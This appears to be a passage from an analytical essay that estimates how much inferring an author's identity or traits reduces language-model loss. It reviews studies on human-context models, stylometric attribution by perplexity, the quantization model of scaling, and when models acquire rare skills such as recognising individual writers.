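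The 2,000 test users were not in HaRT's training data, so it could not have learned their names or habits in training. Soni and colleagues also tested HaRT on new messages from people whose other messages were in the training data. Its loss on these was 0.96 bits lower than GPT-2's, compared with 0.82 or 0.89 bits lower for the unseen users (the paper reports two slightly different perplexities for HaRT on them). Training on a person's other messages therefore lowered the loss by only about 0.1 bits more, which is in the same range as the gains from personal vocabularies. Most of HaRT's advantage was available for anyone whose earlier messages it was given as input.

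*Comparing Pre-trained Human Language Models* (Soni, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up, repeated the comparison on Facebook posts alone, with 4,438 test users. GPT-2 without author history had a perplexity of 36.39, and HaRT had 28.24. The reduction is about 0.37 bits per token, which is 7.6% of HaRT's loss, or 7% of GPT-2's. This is less than half the reduction on the mixed corpus, but five times the largest figure from Welch and colleagues.

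### Why the gains differ more than tenfold

| Experiment | What the better model has | Bits saved per token | Share of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welch and colleagues, larger baseline | Private embeddings | 0.04 | 0.7% |
| Welch and colleagues, original baseline | Private embeddings | 0.07 | 1.2% |
| Shao and colleagues | Word counts from the user's comments | 0.08 | about 1.3%, if the loss is 6 bits |
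| HaRT, Facebook | Earlier messages | 0.37 | 7.6% |
| HaRT, Facebook and Twitter | Earlier messages | 0.89 | 19% |

The main reason for the spread is that earlier messages supply much more than their author's identity. If someone posts the length of their morning run every day in the same format, then after two or three posts a model can predict nearly all of the next one by copying, without inferring anything about the runner. Earlier messages also contain the current topic, friends' names, and the language and tone of the conversation. Most of this is the broad information that an objector would want to keep.

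The baselines make the difference larger still. GPT-2 predicted each message without any preceding text, so it had no context for the opening words. Those words made up a large part of each message, since the messages were short, perhaps 30 tokens on average. In the Reddit experiments, by contrast, the two models being compared differed only in the personal component.

The time between an author's earlier text and the text being predicted also matters. Shao and colleagues built each personal model from comments written in 2016 and tested it on comments from 2018. A breakup or an election that fills someone's messages one week will be gone from them two years later, while a habit such as writing "tho" for "though" may well remain. HaRT used the messages that came immediately before the text it was predicting, so it benefited from passing concerns as well as lasting habits. Soni and colleagues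 designed its user state to follow changing moods and activities as well as stable traits.

Identifying one writer among the corpus's 100,000 takes 16.6 bits, so telling an ideal predictor the author's name could save at most 16.6 bits per message. HaRT's saving, the largest, was about 27 bits for a 30-token message, which exceeds that limit. Either the history supplied a good deal besides the author's identity, or GPT-2 missed many clues in the message itself, and probably both happened.

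By the same reasoning, identifying the platform can't explain the gap between the two HaRT results. In the mixed corpus, an author's history shows whether a message comes from Twitter or Facebook, but that is only one bit per message, or about 0.03 bits per token. If the two platforms supplied equal amounts of text, history would have to save about 1.4 bits per token on Twitter to bring the average to 0.89. Hashtags, repeated usernames and semi-automatic posts might make an author's tweets predictable enough from one another to save that much, although neither paper tests this.

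To isolate the effect of knowing the author, researchers could compare a model's loss when it reads the real author's history with its loss when it reads an equally long history by a different person, matched for platform, topic and date. The difference would approximate how much the loss would rise if the model kept its coarse inferences about the author but lost the finer ones. It would be an upper estimate, because the real history also lets the model copy names and phrases from the author's own messages.

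### Better at guessing age, worse at predicting text

The 2024 paper also tested whether training a model to predict a private trait improves its language modeling. Soni and colleagues trained HaRT further to predict the next token and the author's age at the same time, and called the result GRIT. The correlation between predicted and actual age rose from 0.868 to 0.890, but perplexity worsened from 28.24 to 31.77, an increase of 0.17 bits per token, or 3.5% of HaRT's loss. (One sentence in the paper gives GRIT's perplexity as slightly lower than HaRT's, but the table and a later sentence give it as higher.) A second version, trained to predict the personality trait openness, also got better at predicting its trait, while its perplexity worsened to 30.32.

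The improvement in guessing age is small when measured by correlation, but it matters more for some groups. Among people under 18, the typical error fell from about 2.0 years to 1.6.

This shows that a model can get better at inferring a private trait while getting worse at predicting text, so developers can't assume that a model with a higher loss is worse at profiling people. The original GPT-2 baseline supports this too. Its loss was 0.37 bits higher than HaRT's, yet after fine-tuning (further training on a specific task) it predicted age with a correlation of 0.839 when the researchers averaged its guesses over all of a person's messages.

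The result does not show that knowing someone's age is useless for predicting their words, because HaRT may already have been using most of what age could contribute, and the second objective competed with the first for the same weights. GRIT also had extra training on Facebook posts only, with different settings. The two age scores are not fully comparable either, because HaRT's came from separate fine-tuning in which only the part that updates the user state was trained. Measuring how much age contributes to prediction would require stopping a model from using age and recording how much its loss rises. GRIT instead trains the model to infer age, which is little evidence of how much the loss would rise if the model inferred age less.

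### Telling authors apart by their loss

Another approach gives each author a separate model. If one model has learned only from author X and another only from author Y, their losses on an unsigned text show which author is the better match. Over T tokens, the evidence for X against Y is:

$$\log_2\frac{P_X(\text{text})}{P_Y(\text{text})} = T\,(\text{loss}_Y-\text{loss}_X)$$

If X's model has a loss 0.025 bits per token lower than another author's model, a text of 400 tokens provides 10 bits of evidence, or odds of about 1,000 to 1 in X's favor. On a book of 100,000 tokens, an advantage of 0.0001 bits per token would provide the same evidence. These odds are too extreme because they assume that each model's probabilities accurately describe its author, which is not true of any real model.

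Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, trained a separate small GPT-2 from scratch on each of eight novelists, including Jane Austen, Charles Dickens and Mark Twain. They used about 643,000 tokens per author and trained every model to the same training loss. They then tested all eight models on each held-out book. The model trained on that book's author had the lowest loss in all ten repetitions, which used different held-out books.

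Novels differ in their characters and settings as well as their style, so the researchers repeated the training on altered texts. The models still reliably separated five of the eight authors when only function words, such as "the" and "of", were left. They separated six with only content words and three with only the sequence of parts of speech. The Oz novels provide a further check because L. Frank Baum and his successor, Ruth Plumly Thompson, wrote about the same fictional world. The models told the two apart and also favoured the right author on one non-Oz book by each. They attributed the fifteenth Oz book, published under Baum's name, to Thompson, as most scholars do.

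Identifying which of eight authors wrote a whole book is an easy test. Huang, Murakami and Grieve (2024), in *ALMs*, fine-tuned one GPT-2 for each of 50 authors and tested the models on much shorter texts. On full blog posts, which averaged 122 tokens, the model with the lowest perplexity was the true author's 83.6% of the time. Accuracy was still 70% when they cut the posts to 40 tokens. News articles had to be 400 tokens long to reach 70%, perhaps because a news agency's reporters have to follow a common style.

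Fano's inequality converts these accuracies into bits of information about the author. Identifying one of 50 equally likely authors takes 5.6 bits, and a method can be right 70% of the time only if the text provides at least 3.1 of them. The oracle gain equals this information, so telling an ideal predictor which of the 50 bloggers was writing would reduce its total loss on the first 40 tokens by 3.1 to 5.6 bits, or 0.08 to 0.14 bits per token. For the first 400 tokens of a news article, the reduction would be 0.008 to 0.014 bits per token.

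The same calculation can be used to check the results of Welch and colleagues, who also attributed posts by lowest perplexity and chose the right one of 100 users 36% of the time. If they attributed each post separately, an average post of 29 tokens must contain at least 1.5 bits of information about its author, or 0.05 bits per token. They directly measured a saving of 0.04 to 0.07 bits per token. Two different methods therefore give similar estimates for short informal posts, around 0.05 to 0.1 bits per token.

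All of these figures partly reflect topic. Huang and colleagues warn that authors' favourite subjects may have raised the accuracy, and a blogger who writes only about baseball is easy to pick out from 49 who don't. The figures also come from authors whose writing gave the models a lot of text to learn from. In the data that Shao and colleagues used, half of all Reddit users wrote no more than 20 comments a year, and the average comment had 13 words. A model can learn far less about such people, so a share of 1% is more likely to be too high than too low.

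### Forcing a model to assume the wrong author

Training a separate model for every author on the internet is impractical, so Gwern's *Quantifying Truesight With SAEs* proposes using one large model for all of them. An experimenter would run many texts by author X through the model and use a sparse autoencoder to list the features each text activates. They would drop the features that change with the subject and keep those that stay active across most of X's writing as X's "persona". They would then hold those features fixed while the model predicts a text by author Y, and measure how much its loss rises.

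Next, the experimenter gives the model some true facts about Y, such as age, sex and location. If these facts undo, say, 60% of the damage, they account for 60% of what the model gained from knowing about the author. This second step is more useful for the objection because it would divide that gain between a few ordinary traits and everything else.

Gwern's figure of 0.01 bits per character is an illustrative guess. At roughly four characters per token, it would be 0.04 bits per token, or 1.3% of a loss of 3 bits per token. Its agreement with the figures from Reddit is therefore a coincidence.

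The test overstates the share because it forces a false assumption about the author on the model. It would also count any harm from interfering with the network. Holding features at fixed values could put the model in a state it never reaches in ordinary use, and its predictions might suffer whichever author was assumed. A sensible control is to fix Y's own persona while the model reads Y. If the loss rises there too, that increase comes from the interference and should be subtracted.

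Stropkay and colleagues in effect ran a small version of this test, with a separate model for each author. They define the distance between two authors as the extra loss when each author's model is tested on the other's book, averaged over both directions. This distance measures the loss added by assuming the wrong author, so it too would overstate the loss share.

### Larger and newer models

Every result so far comes from a model with at most a few hundred million parameters. In *Addressing the Ecological Fallacy in Larger LMs with Human Context*, Soni, Kunjadiya and colleagues (2026) tested whether author history still helps the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They measured performance on eight tasks instead of perplexity, so their results don't measure the effect on loss. For each task, they fine-tuned the model either on single documents or on documents together with the author's other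 writing.

History helped most with predicting how many stars a reviewer had given. On a scale where 100 is perfect, scores rose from 70.9 to 74.4 for businesses, from 65.3 to 69.2 for books, from 65.3 to 68.8 for electronics and from 66.4 to 67.5 for films. History helps here because "not bad" may mean five stars from one reviewer and three from another. The correlation for age also rose, from 0.882 to 0.916.

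Scores did not improve on two tasks. They went from 71.4 to 69.1 for judging whether a tweet was for or against a position such as legal abortion, and from 76.4 to 76.1 for judging a tweet's sentiment. Neither change was statistically significant. The typical author in both datasets had only one tweet, so there was usually no history to use. Results for identifying a writer's occupation were inconsistent. The score did not improve in the main run, but it rose by about five points in two repetitions with different random seeds. It also rose by five points in the main run when the model first received extra next-token training on text grouped by author.

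These gains are evidence that information about individuals has practical uses, but they are weak evidence against the objection. A review site already has its customers' past reviews and could give them to a model, so the model would not need to be able to identify a stranger from a paragraph. Two of the eight tasks, predicting age and occupation, are inferences that an objector would want to remove. None of the eight tests programming, mathematics or answering factual questions, where knowing the author seems much less likely to help.

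The study also suggests that a model's answers can badly understate what its activations reveal about an author. When Soni and colleagues gave the chat version of the model a person's posts and asked for that person's age, its answers had a correlation of only 0.145 with the true age. A linear classifier trained on the base model's activations reached 0.853. The comparison is imperfect because the two versions of the model differ and the classifier had thousands of labelled examples to learn from.

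There seems to be no published measurement, in bits per token, of what author information is worth to a current frontier model. The older figures could be wrong for such a model in either direction. A stronger model recognises authors from fewer words, so telling it who is writing should help less, even if the inference itself contributes more. Its total loss is also lower, which turns the same number of bits into a larger share. A saving of 0.07 bits is 1.2% of a 6-bit loss but 2.3% of a 3-bit one. (Comparing the two losses is only approximate, because recent models split words into smaller tokens.)

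*Rethinking Personalization in Large Language Models at the Token Level* (2026) describes a method called PerContrast, which computes the probability of each token in a response twice, once with information about the user in the prompt and once without it. The difference shows how much the token depends on that information, and PerContrast uses it to give extra weight in training to the tokens that matter most for personalisation. The same comparison, averaged over text that the user wrote, would measure how many bits the information takes off the loss of any model whose token probabilities are available. But a model without a user profile in its prompt can still infer the same facts from the text. The comparison would therefore measure only what the profile adds to those inferences, and a model that could already infer everything in the profile would show no reduction in loss.

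## Breaking the loss down by token and by skill

The savings in the Reddit and Facebook experiments are averages over every token. A saving of 0.05 bits could mean that nearly every token became slightly easier to predict, or that one token in a hundred became much easier and the rest did not change. To tell these cases apart, we have to look at the loss on individual tokens and at the separate skills that lower it.

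### Which tokens make up the loss

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) recorded the loss on individual tokens for Pythia, a family of open language models. The models they used had 19 million to 6.4 billion non-embedding parameters, and the test text was about 10 million tokens from The Pile, the dataset used to train Pythia.

Losses close to zero were by far the most common, and larger models reached them on more of the text. But those tokens add very little to the mean loss. Most of it comes from tokens with a loss of 5 to 10 bits, which the model had given a probability between 3% and 0.1%. In an invented example where half of all tokens have a loss of 0.05 bits, a quarter have 2 bits and a quarter have 8 bits, the mean is about 2.5 bits. The hardest quarter of the tokens contributes 79% of that, and the easiest half contributes 1%.

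An inference about the author can't save more on a token than the token's whole loss, so it has to help mainly on hard tokens, where the loss is high. For example, doubling the probability of one token in twenty would save one bit on each of those tokens, which could account for an average saving of 0.05 bits per token. Much of the loss on hard tokens would probably remain after any such inference, since even a person's close friends can't guess which restaurant that person will mention next.

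A small difference in average loss can also hide large differences on individual tokens. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained two models with 1.4 billion parameters on the same 100 million tokens. One was also trained to predict the next token with random parts of the earlier text masked. Its average loss was only 0.04 bits per token lower than the other's, which is close to the reduction from knowing the author's identity on Reddit. But its loss was at least 1.4 bits lower on 6.6% of tokens and at least 1.4 bits higher on 5.4%. Most of these large differences, which affected about one token in eight, cancelled out in the average.

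At the positions where the masked training helped most, the correct token was often a common one, such as "and" or a comma. These tokens were hard to predict because the text before them contained rare names, a mixture of scripts or broken pieces of words. A token's frequency is therefore a poor guide to whether predicting it takes rare knowledge.

### The quantization model

Michaud and colleagues wanted to explain why the average loss falls smoothly as models grow, even though particular abilities sometimes appear suddenly. They proposed that models learn indivisible pieces of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta. Recalling a certain fact might be one quantum, and adding numbers might be another. The theory rests on three hypotheses:

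1. A model has either learned a quantum or not, and its performance depends only on which quanta it has learned.
2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and well-trained models learn the most useful ones first. A larger model gets further down the same list.
3. The frequencies with which text calls for the quanta follow a power law.

If *k* is a quantum's position on the list, the fraction of tokens that need it is

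$$p_k=\frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

Here α determines how quickly the frequencies fall, and the Riemann zeta function ζ just makes the fractions add up to 1.

Suppose that every token needs exactly one quantum, and that its loss is *b* bits until the model learns that quantum and *a* bits afterwards. A model that has learned the first *n* quanta still has a loss of *b* on every token that needs a later one. Its average loss is therefore

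$$L_n = a+(b-a)\sum_{k>n}p_k \;\approx\; a+\frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

The sum is the fraction of tokens that need a quantum the model lacks. An integral approximates it well when *n* is large. If every quantum uses the same number of parameters, *n* is proportional to model size, so the loss falls towards *a* as a power law in model size with exponent α.

The amount of training text can also limit *n*. If a model needs a minimum number of examples to learn a quantum, then a model trained on *D* tokens will learn a number of quanta proportional to *D* to the power 1/(1+α). The loss then falls slightly more slowly with data than with model size, with an exponent of α/(1+α).

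Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 for size on the first six Pythia models. They left out the seventh and largest, which did not fit the curve. With this exponent, a model ten times as large has 17% less loss above the floor *a*.

They also built an artificial case in which the theory should hold. A small network had to learn 500 tasks whose frequencies followed a power law. Each task was to determine whether a particular set of three bits contained an odd or even number of ones. The loss on each task stayed level and then dropped abruptly, usually earlier for the more common tasks, while the average over all 500 fell smoothly. The experiment shows that many sudden drops can average out to a smooth curve, but not that language models learn this way.

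### One rare skill and all of them together

Let the reducible loss be *b* − *a*, the whole difference between a model that has learned no quanta and one that has learned them all. Quantum number *k* accounts for a fraction p_k of it. With α at 0.083, ζ(1.083) is about 12.6, and the fraction for the millionth quantum is

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000^{-1.083}}{12.6}\approx 2.5\times10^{-8}$$

or 2.5 parts in 100 million. No realistic measurement of average loss would detect its removal. But all the quanta beyond the millionth together account for

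$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000^{-0.083}}{0.083\times12.6}\approx 0.30$$

or 30% of the reducible loss. The first thousand account for 46%. The later quanta add up to so much because their frequencies fall so slowly. A quantum ten times further down the list is about 12 times rarer, but there are ten times as many quanta at that depth.

If recognising gwern is a quantum somewhere past the millionth, a model could forget it with no visible effect on its loss, so the objection's first premise holds for that skill. But forgetting many rare skills together would have a visible effect. The half million quanta after the millionth together account for 1% of the reducible loss. If a model had learned a billion quanta and then forgot all but the first million, its loss would rise to that of a model a thousandth of its size.

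Inferences about authors would make up only part of that class, and nobody has measured how large a part. The rest would be obscure facts, rare words, minor programming languages and much else unrelated to who is writing. If one in a hundred uses of the quanta beyond the millionth involved recognising a particular person, this would account for 0.3% of the reducible loss. Removing the ability from a given model would raise its loss by less than that, because the model has not learned all the quanta. A model with a billion quanta would have learned rare ones worth 13% of the reducible loss, rather than the full 30%.

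The list also ranks skills by usefulness, not sensitivity. A writer's sex or native language may affect word choice in much personal text, so the quanta for guessing these traits, if they exist, could be near the top. Removing a model's ability to guess private traits would therefore not remove only rare skills.

### Bylines and ordinary words

Inferring the author can reduce loss a little on many tokens or a lot on a few, and bylines are the clearest example of a large reduction. With a million equally likely authors, as in the earlier example, the loss on the name is about 20 bits if the predictor has no information about who wrote the text, and almost zero if it has identified the author.

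Suppose that documents are 1,000 tokens long and that one in ten ends with a byline. If recognising the author saves 20 bits on each byline, the average saving is 2 bits per document. At 3 bits per token, a document's total loss is 3,000 bits, so bylines account for a saving of less than 0.07%. In the earlier example, inferring the author saved at least 30 bits on the other words of a document this long. Under these assumptions, the saving on ordinary words is at least 15 times the saving on bylines, so deleting every byline from the training text would leave most of the reward for recognising authors in place.

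The 2 bits are probably an overestimate for formal bylines, because many come at the top of a document, where there is no earlier text to infer the author from. The names of prolific authors also add less than 20 bits of loss to begin with. On the other hand, writers name themselves in email sign-offs and quoted messages too, which the example doesn't include.

The saving for a single author is far smaller. The Pythia training text has about 300 billion tokens, so at 3 bits per token the total loss on it is 900 billion bits. An author with 1,000 signed documents in that text would offer a saving of 20,000 bits on bylines, or about 2 parts in 100 million of the total loss. By coincidence, this is about the same as the fraction of the reducible loss that the millionth quantum accounts for. For an author with ten signed documents, the saving would be a hundred times smaller.

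A model that already distinguishes authors to predict their ordinary words only has to connect each style with a name. If bylines were the only reason to learn names, the figures above would make it surprising that models learn to name anyone. The loss on bylines alone could therefore predict poorly which names a model learns.

### Tokens that depend on several skills

The calculation for the millionth quantum assumed that each token needs only one quantum. Michaud and colleagues use terms from genetics and call a token monogenic if a single quantum determines how well a model predicts it, and polygenic if several quanta help. As models get larger, the loss on a monogenic token should stay level and then drop at one size. The loss on a polygenic token should fall at several sizes, or so gradually that no step stands out.

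"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" plots the loss on individual tokens across the Pythia models. The loss on some tokens drops sharply, but on most tokens it improves at several model sizes. If models do learn discrete skills, which the paper calls quanta, then most tokens in real text are polygenic, meaning that several quanta help predict them.

The ordinary words that reveal an author are probably polygenic too. Suppose grammar alone gives "whilst" a probability of 0.1% at some point in a comment. Recognising British English raises this to 1%, and recognising the writer's habits raises it to 4%. The dialect saves 3.3 bits and the habits save 2 more. If the model had not recognised the dialect separately, identifying the writer would have saved all 5.3 bits. The saving from one quantum therefore depends on which others the model has learned, so we can't divide the loss among them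 by counting how often each is used.

A byline looks more like a monogenic token, one whose prediction depends on a single skill, because predicting the name depends mostly on guessing the author. But that guess may draw on dozens of small writing habits, some of which only larger models learn to recognize. The byline test by janus compared two models, which is too few to show whether accuracy at naming authors rises suddenly or gradually with size. Finding out would require testing models across a range of sizes.

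### Sudden learning behind a smooth average

Because most tokens are polygenic, plotting the loss on each token separately does not isolate individual skills. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, divide the loss further with a method called POLCA (projection-oriented loss change allocation). The parameter values of a network with a million parameters can be treated as a point in a million-dimensional space, and every training step moves that point. POLCA calculates how much of each token's change in loss came from movement in each of a set of directions in that space.

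For a small step, the change in the loss on a token *x* is approximately

$$\Delta L(x)\approx\sum_{d}\big(\nabla L(x)\cdot d\big)\,\big(\Delta\theta\cdot d\big)$$

where Δθ is the step and the *d*'s are directions at right angles to one another. The first bracket is the slope of the token's loss in direction *d*, and the second is how far the step went in that direction. (The full method adds a correction for curvature.) Suppose that movement in one direction lowers the loss on a token by 1 bit, while movement in another raises it by 0.9 bits. An ordinary plot shows a fall of 0.1 bits, and both large changes stay hidden.

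Kangaslahti and colleagues found the directions in which the loss curved most sharply at successive points in training, and kept those along which the average loss fell. For each direction, they added up every token's changes in loss over time and grouped tokens with similarly shaped curves. Tokens whose loss falls at the same time through movement in the same direction probably depend on the same skill.

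They first tried POLCA on a case where they knew the skills, a transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Some digits of the answer require carrying a one from the column to the right. When they grouped digits by their ordinary loss curves, no group contained more than 51% carries, while POLCA produced a group with 97%. More than a third of the POLCA groups improved suddenly after the average loss had levelled off, but none of the ordinary groups did.

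They then trained a model with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group of tokens with a simple grammatical description, such as "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. One direction involved both phrases that rename the noun before them ("my brother, a vet") and similar phrases in lists, and predictions for one group improved as predictions for the other worsened. The improvements were generally larger than the setbacks.

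A flat average loss is therefore weak evidence that a model has stopped learning new skills. This experiment could hardly have shown whether recognising authors is one of the skills that models learn suddenly. The researchers labelled each group using the token in question and the three before it, which would not reveal that the tokens in a group had the same author. Wikipedia is also a poor place to look, because many people edit each article and follow a common style. Signed forum comments would make a better test. Kangaslahti and colleagues used the method only on small models, and scaling it up would be difficult because it requires a lot of computation at frequent points during training.

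### Evidence for and against discrete skills

Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. They acknowledge that a smooth process might explain gradual improvement on most tokens more simply than many small steps would. They had only one training run for each model size, so some of the apparent jumps could be noise. They also treat quanta as independent, although some skills may depend on others.

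The researchers looked for quanta directly by computing how training on each of 10,000 tokens would change the smallest Pythia model's parameters, then grouping the tokens whose changes were similar. Many of the groups made sense, including one of tokens that continue a numbered sequence. But the researchers chose only tokens on which the model's loss was below about 0.14 bits. Such tokens contribute almost nothing to the average loss, so the groups provide little evidence about the hard tokens on which knowing the author could help.

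The theory also predicts how loss falls over training, but this prediction did not fit well. With α at 0.083, the loss should fall as a power of the number of training steps, with an exponent of about 0.077. Michaud and colleagues measured exponents between 0.037 and 0.06 in Pythia's training runs.

Training on limited text provides a fairer test. The widely used Chinchilla scaling law adds a term for model size to a term for data, which implies that extra text benefits a small model as much as a large one. If the quantization model is right, a small model lacks the capacity to learn the rare skills in the extra text, so the benefit should increase with model size. Xu and colleagues trained models of five sizes on four amounts of text, from 100 million to 400 million tokens, repeated many times, and found that the benefit did increase with model size.

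A formula based on quanta fitted the 20 results with a typical error of 0.018 bits per token, compared with 0.038 for the Chinchilla law, even though the quanta formula has one fewer adjustable parameter. A modified version fitted best, with an error of 0.012 bits. It adds an adjustable parameter for how sharply the limit on learning shifts from model size to data. The same ranking held on another group's data. This is good evidence that size and data limit learning jointly, but it doesn't show that skills are discrete, because a theory of gradual learning could predict the same pattern.

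Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, tested whether networks learn in discrete steps, using artificial tasks similar to the ones with odd and even bits. With 64 tasks, the fall in the average loss was 22.6 times as spread out as the drop on a typical task. They also built tasks that each combined two skills. On one, the loss fell to half a bit when the network learned one skill, stayed there, and dropped again when it learned the other. The loss on a polygenic token should fall in steps like this if only a few quanta are involved.

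In Minniti and colleagues' theory, the order in which a model learns skills depends on difficulty as well as frequency. A skill's priority is how often examples require it, divided by how hard it is to learn given what the model has already learned. A model can therefore learn a rare but easy skill before a common but hard one, and it can learn a narrow inference before it has learned everything more useful. They recovered candidate quanta from a small transformer that learned to write numbers as English words, and the model generally learned the rarer quanta later. They have not tested the theory on ordinary text, and they say it is unclear how far it applies to complex skills that may develop gradually.

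A power law in the loss isn't proof of quanta either, because several other theories predict one. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) relates it to two statistical properties of language. The paper also cites work by Barkeshli and colleagues, who found power-law scaling in models trained on random walks on graphs, even though that data has no explicit power law in it. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* derives the scaling law from how vocabulary and entropy grow in longer texts, without dividing what a model learns into skills. It doesn't explain why entropy grows that way.

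In *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, Liu attributes part of the loss to interference. A network has to represent many more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere with one another. This part of the loss shrinks in inverse proportion to the network's width. If that is correct, removing a rare feature might slightly improve the network's use of the others, so the loss would rise by less than the feature had reduced it. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* combines the quantization model with an older theory in which a network gradually approximates a smooth, low-dimensional surface. If this view is right, a list of separate skills may suit some data much better than other data.

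### How much the rare skills are worth

The 30% figure depends heavily on α, and there are two reasons to think 0.083 is too low. Michaud and colleagues obtained it by fitting a power law to the whole loss, as if a perfect model would have no loss. If half of the loss were irreducible, the reducible half would have to fall about twice as fast to produce the same curve, and α would be about 0.17. According to Minniti and colleagues' theory, if rarer skills take up more parameters than common ones, the loss also falls more slowly with model size than α alone would imply, so the true α is higher than the measured exponent.

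Other evidence also suggests a higher value. Xu and colleagues' best fit has a data exponent of 0.125, which corresponds to an α of about 0.14. Michaud and colleagues expected the size of the groups they found in the smallest Pythia model to fall with rank at a slope of −1.08, but the slope was steeper, at −1.24. Taken at face value, that gives an α of 0.24.

| Basis for α | α | Millionth quantum, parts per 100 million of reducible loss | All quanta beyond the millionth |
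|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia's loss | 0.083 | 2.5 | 30% |
| Xu and colleagues' fit | 0.14 | 1.8 | 13% |
| Pythia's loss, if half is irreducible | 0.17 | 1.5 | 9% |
| Groups of tokens in the smallest Pythia model | 0.24 | 0.8 | 3% |

The fraction for one rare quantum is negligible in every row, but the combined fraction varies tenfold. Even the 3% in the last row is very uncertain. Michaud and colleagues put the error in their slope at 0.2 or more, and making the slope 0.2 steeper or shallower changes the 3% to 0.2% or 56%, respectively. When they tried the same grouping method on artificial tasks with a known slope of −1.4, it gave about −1.1. If the method makes the same error on Pythia, the true slope there is steeper than −1.24 and the combined fraction is even smaller.

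The figures also depend on the assumption that every quantum reduces the loss by the same number of bits each time a model uses it. Rare skills may reduce it by more, as the byline example suggests, because they can make an otherwise very improbable token likely. Michaud and colleagues work out a version in which each quantum predicts one token, and the loss on that token without the quantum depends on how rare the token is. With α at 0.083, the quanta beyond the millionth would account for about 62% of the reducible loss, and the millionth alone for about 3 parts in 100 million. That version is too extreme for a real model, whose vocabulary is far smaller than a million tokens, but it shows that the total could be higher than 30% as well as lower.

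All of these percentages are extrapolations. Michaud and colleagues measured their slope between the 100th and 1,000th groups, using 10,000 tokens. If the millionth quantum is as rare as the first row of the table implies, the chance that any of those tokens depended on it is about 1 in 4,000.

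## How narrow inference abilities grow with scale

A skill as rare as the millionth quantum barely affects the average loss, so researchers have to test for it directly to find out when models acquire it. The ability to infer authors and their traits might improve in step with the average loss, lag behind it, or appear abruptly once the loss is low enough. A long lag would support the objection, because a slightly weaker model could then be almost as good at prediction but much worse at identifying people.

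### Separate curves for knowledge and code

Most scaling studies track only the average loss on held-out text. *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues, 2025) fitted separate curves for answering factual questions and for writing code. The researchers trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets, the largest 500 times the smallest. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so at a fixed budget, a bigger model trains on less text. The smallest budget, 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, can train 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens or 200 million parameters on 5 billion. At each budget, the researchers looked for the model size with the lowest loss on the correct answers to 19 sets of test questions.

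For factual questions, the best model was larger and trained on less text than the one that minimised the average loss, while for code it was smaller and trained on more. The training mixture might have caused this, since 58% of it was rich in facts and only 20% was code, so Roberts and colleagues varied the proportions at the smallest budget, raising the factual share from 22% to 85% and the code share from 11% to over 80%. A larger share of relevant text increased the best model size for both skills, but at equal shares the best model was still larger for factual questions than for code.

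Roberts and colleagues suggest that facts are harder to compress than code. One rule of syntax applies to millions of programs, while a model has to store each person's birthday separately. Tests that covered many programming languages, including rarer ones, also favoured larger models. This fits the explanation, but the researchers could not confirm it on held-out tests.

The study also shows that average loss depends on the text used to measure it. As the researchers added code to the training mixture, the loss on web pages rose and the loss on source code fell. At the smallest budget, the best model size differed by more than 30% depending on which text they used to measure loss, and by nearly 50% for some mixtures. Anyone comparing author recognition with average loss therefore has to say what text the average covers. A model could get much better at predicting forum comments while its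 loss on source code barely changed.

### Abilities plotted against loss

Model size alone is an unreliable guide to ability because a small model trained on a lot of text can match a larger one trained on less. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted task scores against training loss instead. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 tasks. On each task, models with the same loss had nearly the same scores, whatever their size.

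On eight of the tasks, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. One of these was TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that the models had to answer from memory. Its rank correlation between score and loss was −0.996. The other four tasks were two sets of exam questions and two sets of mathematical word problems. Scores on these stayed at the level of random guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2 in the paper's units, or 3.2 bits per token, and then began to rise.

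In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if large models have it but small ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the small ones. Critics replied that such jumps may come from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for getting closer to the right answer. Du and colleagues rescored the exam questions by the probability a model gave the right option, and still found the threshold.

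The 3.2-bit figure applies only to this training text and this way of splitting words into tokens. Du and colleagues warn that losses from models trained on different text are not directly comparable. They also note that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, can improve scores on tasks such as the exams, so a chat model's ability may not match what its original training loss would predict.

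### When a model learns to recognise one person

Neither study tested author recognition, but naming gwern from his style is more like answering TriviaQA questions than doing mathematics, because the model must have stored something about him. That suggests steady improvement without a threshold. However, TriviaQA scores are averages over thousands of questions, and some of the facts appear in far more training documents than others. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) found that a model's accuracy on a question depends strongly on how many training documents mention both the subject of the question and its answer. It also estimated that the models of that time would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with little support in the training text.

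If the quantization model is right, the smooth TriviaQA curve combines many abrupt gains, starting with the most common facts. Models would likewise learn to recognise the most prolific authors first and more obscure ones later. Accuracy averaged over thousands of authors might improve steadily, yet a writer who tests new models only on their own prose could see them fail for years and then suddenly succeed. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) survey the field in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* and conclude that common ways of evaluating models obscure how they perform on rare knowledge. A benchmark of famous authors would also obscure how well models recognise lesser-known ones.

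A model should begin to guess private traits such as a writer's age at a much smaller size than it needs to recognise any one person, because many writers are the same age.

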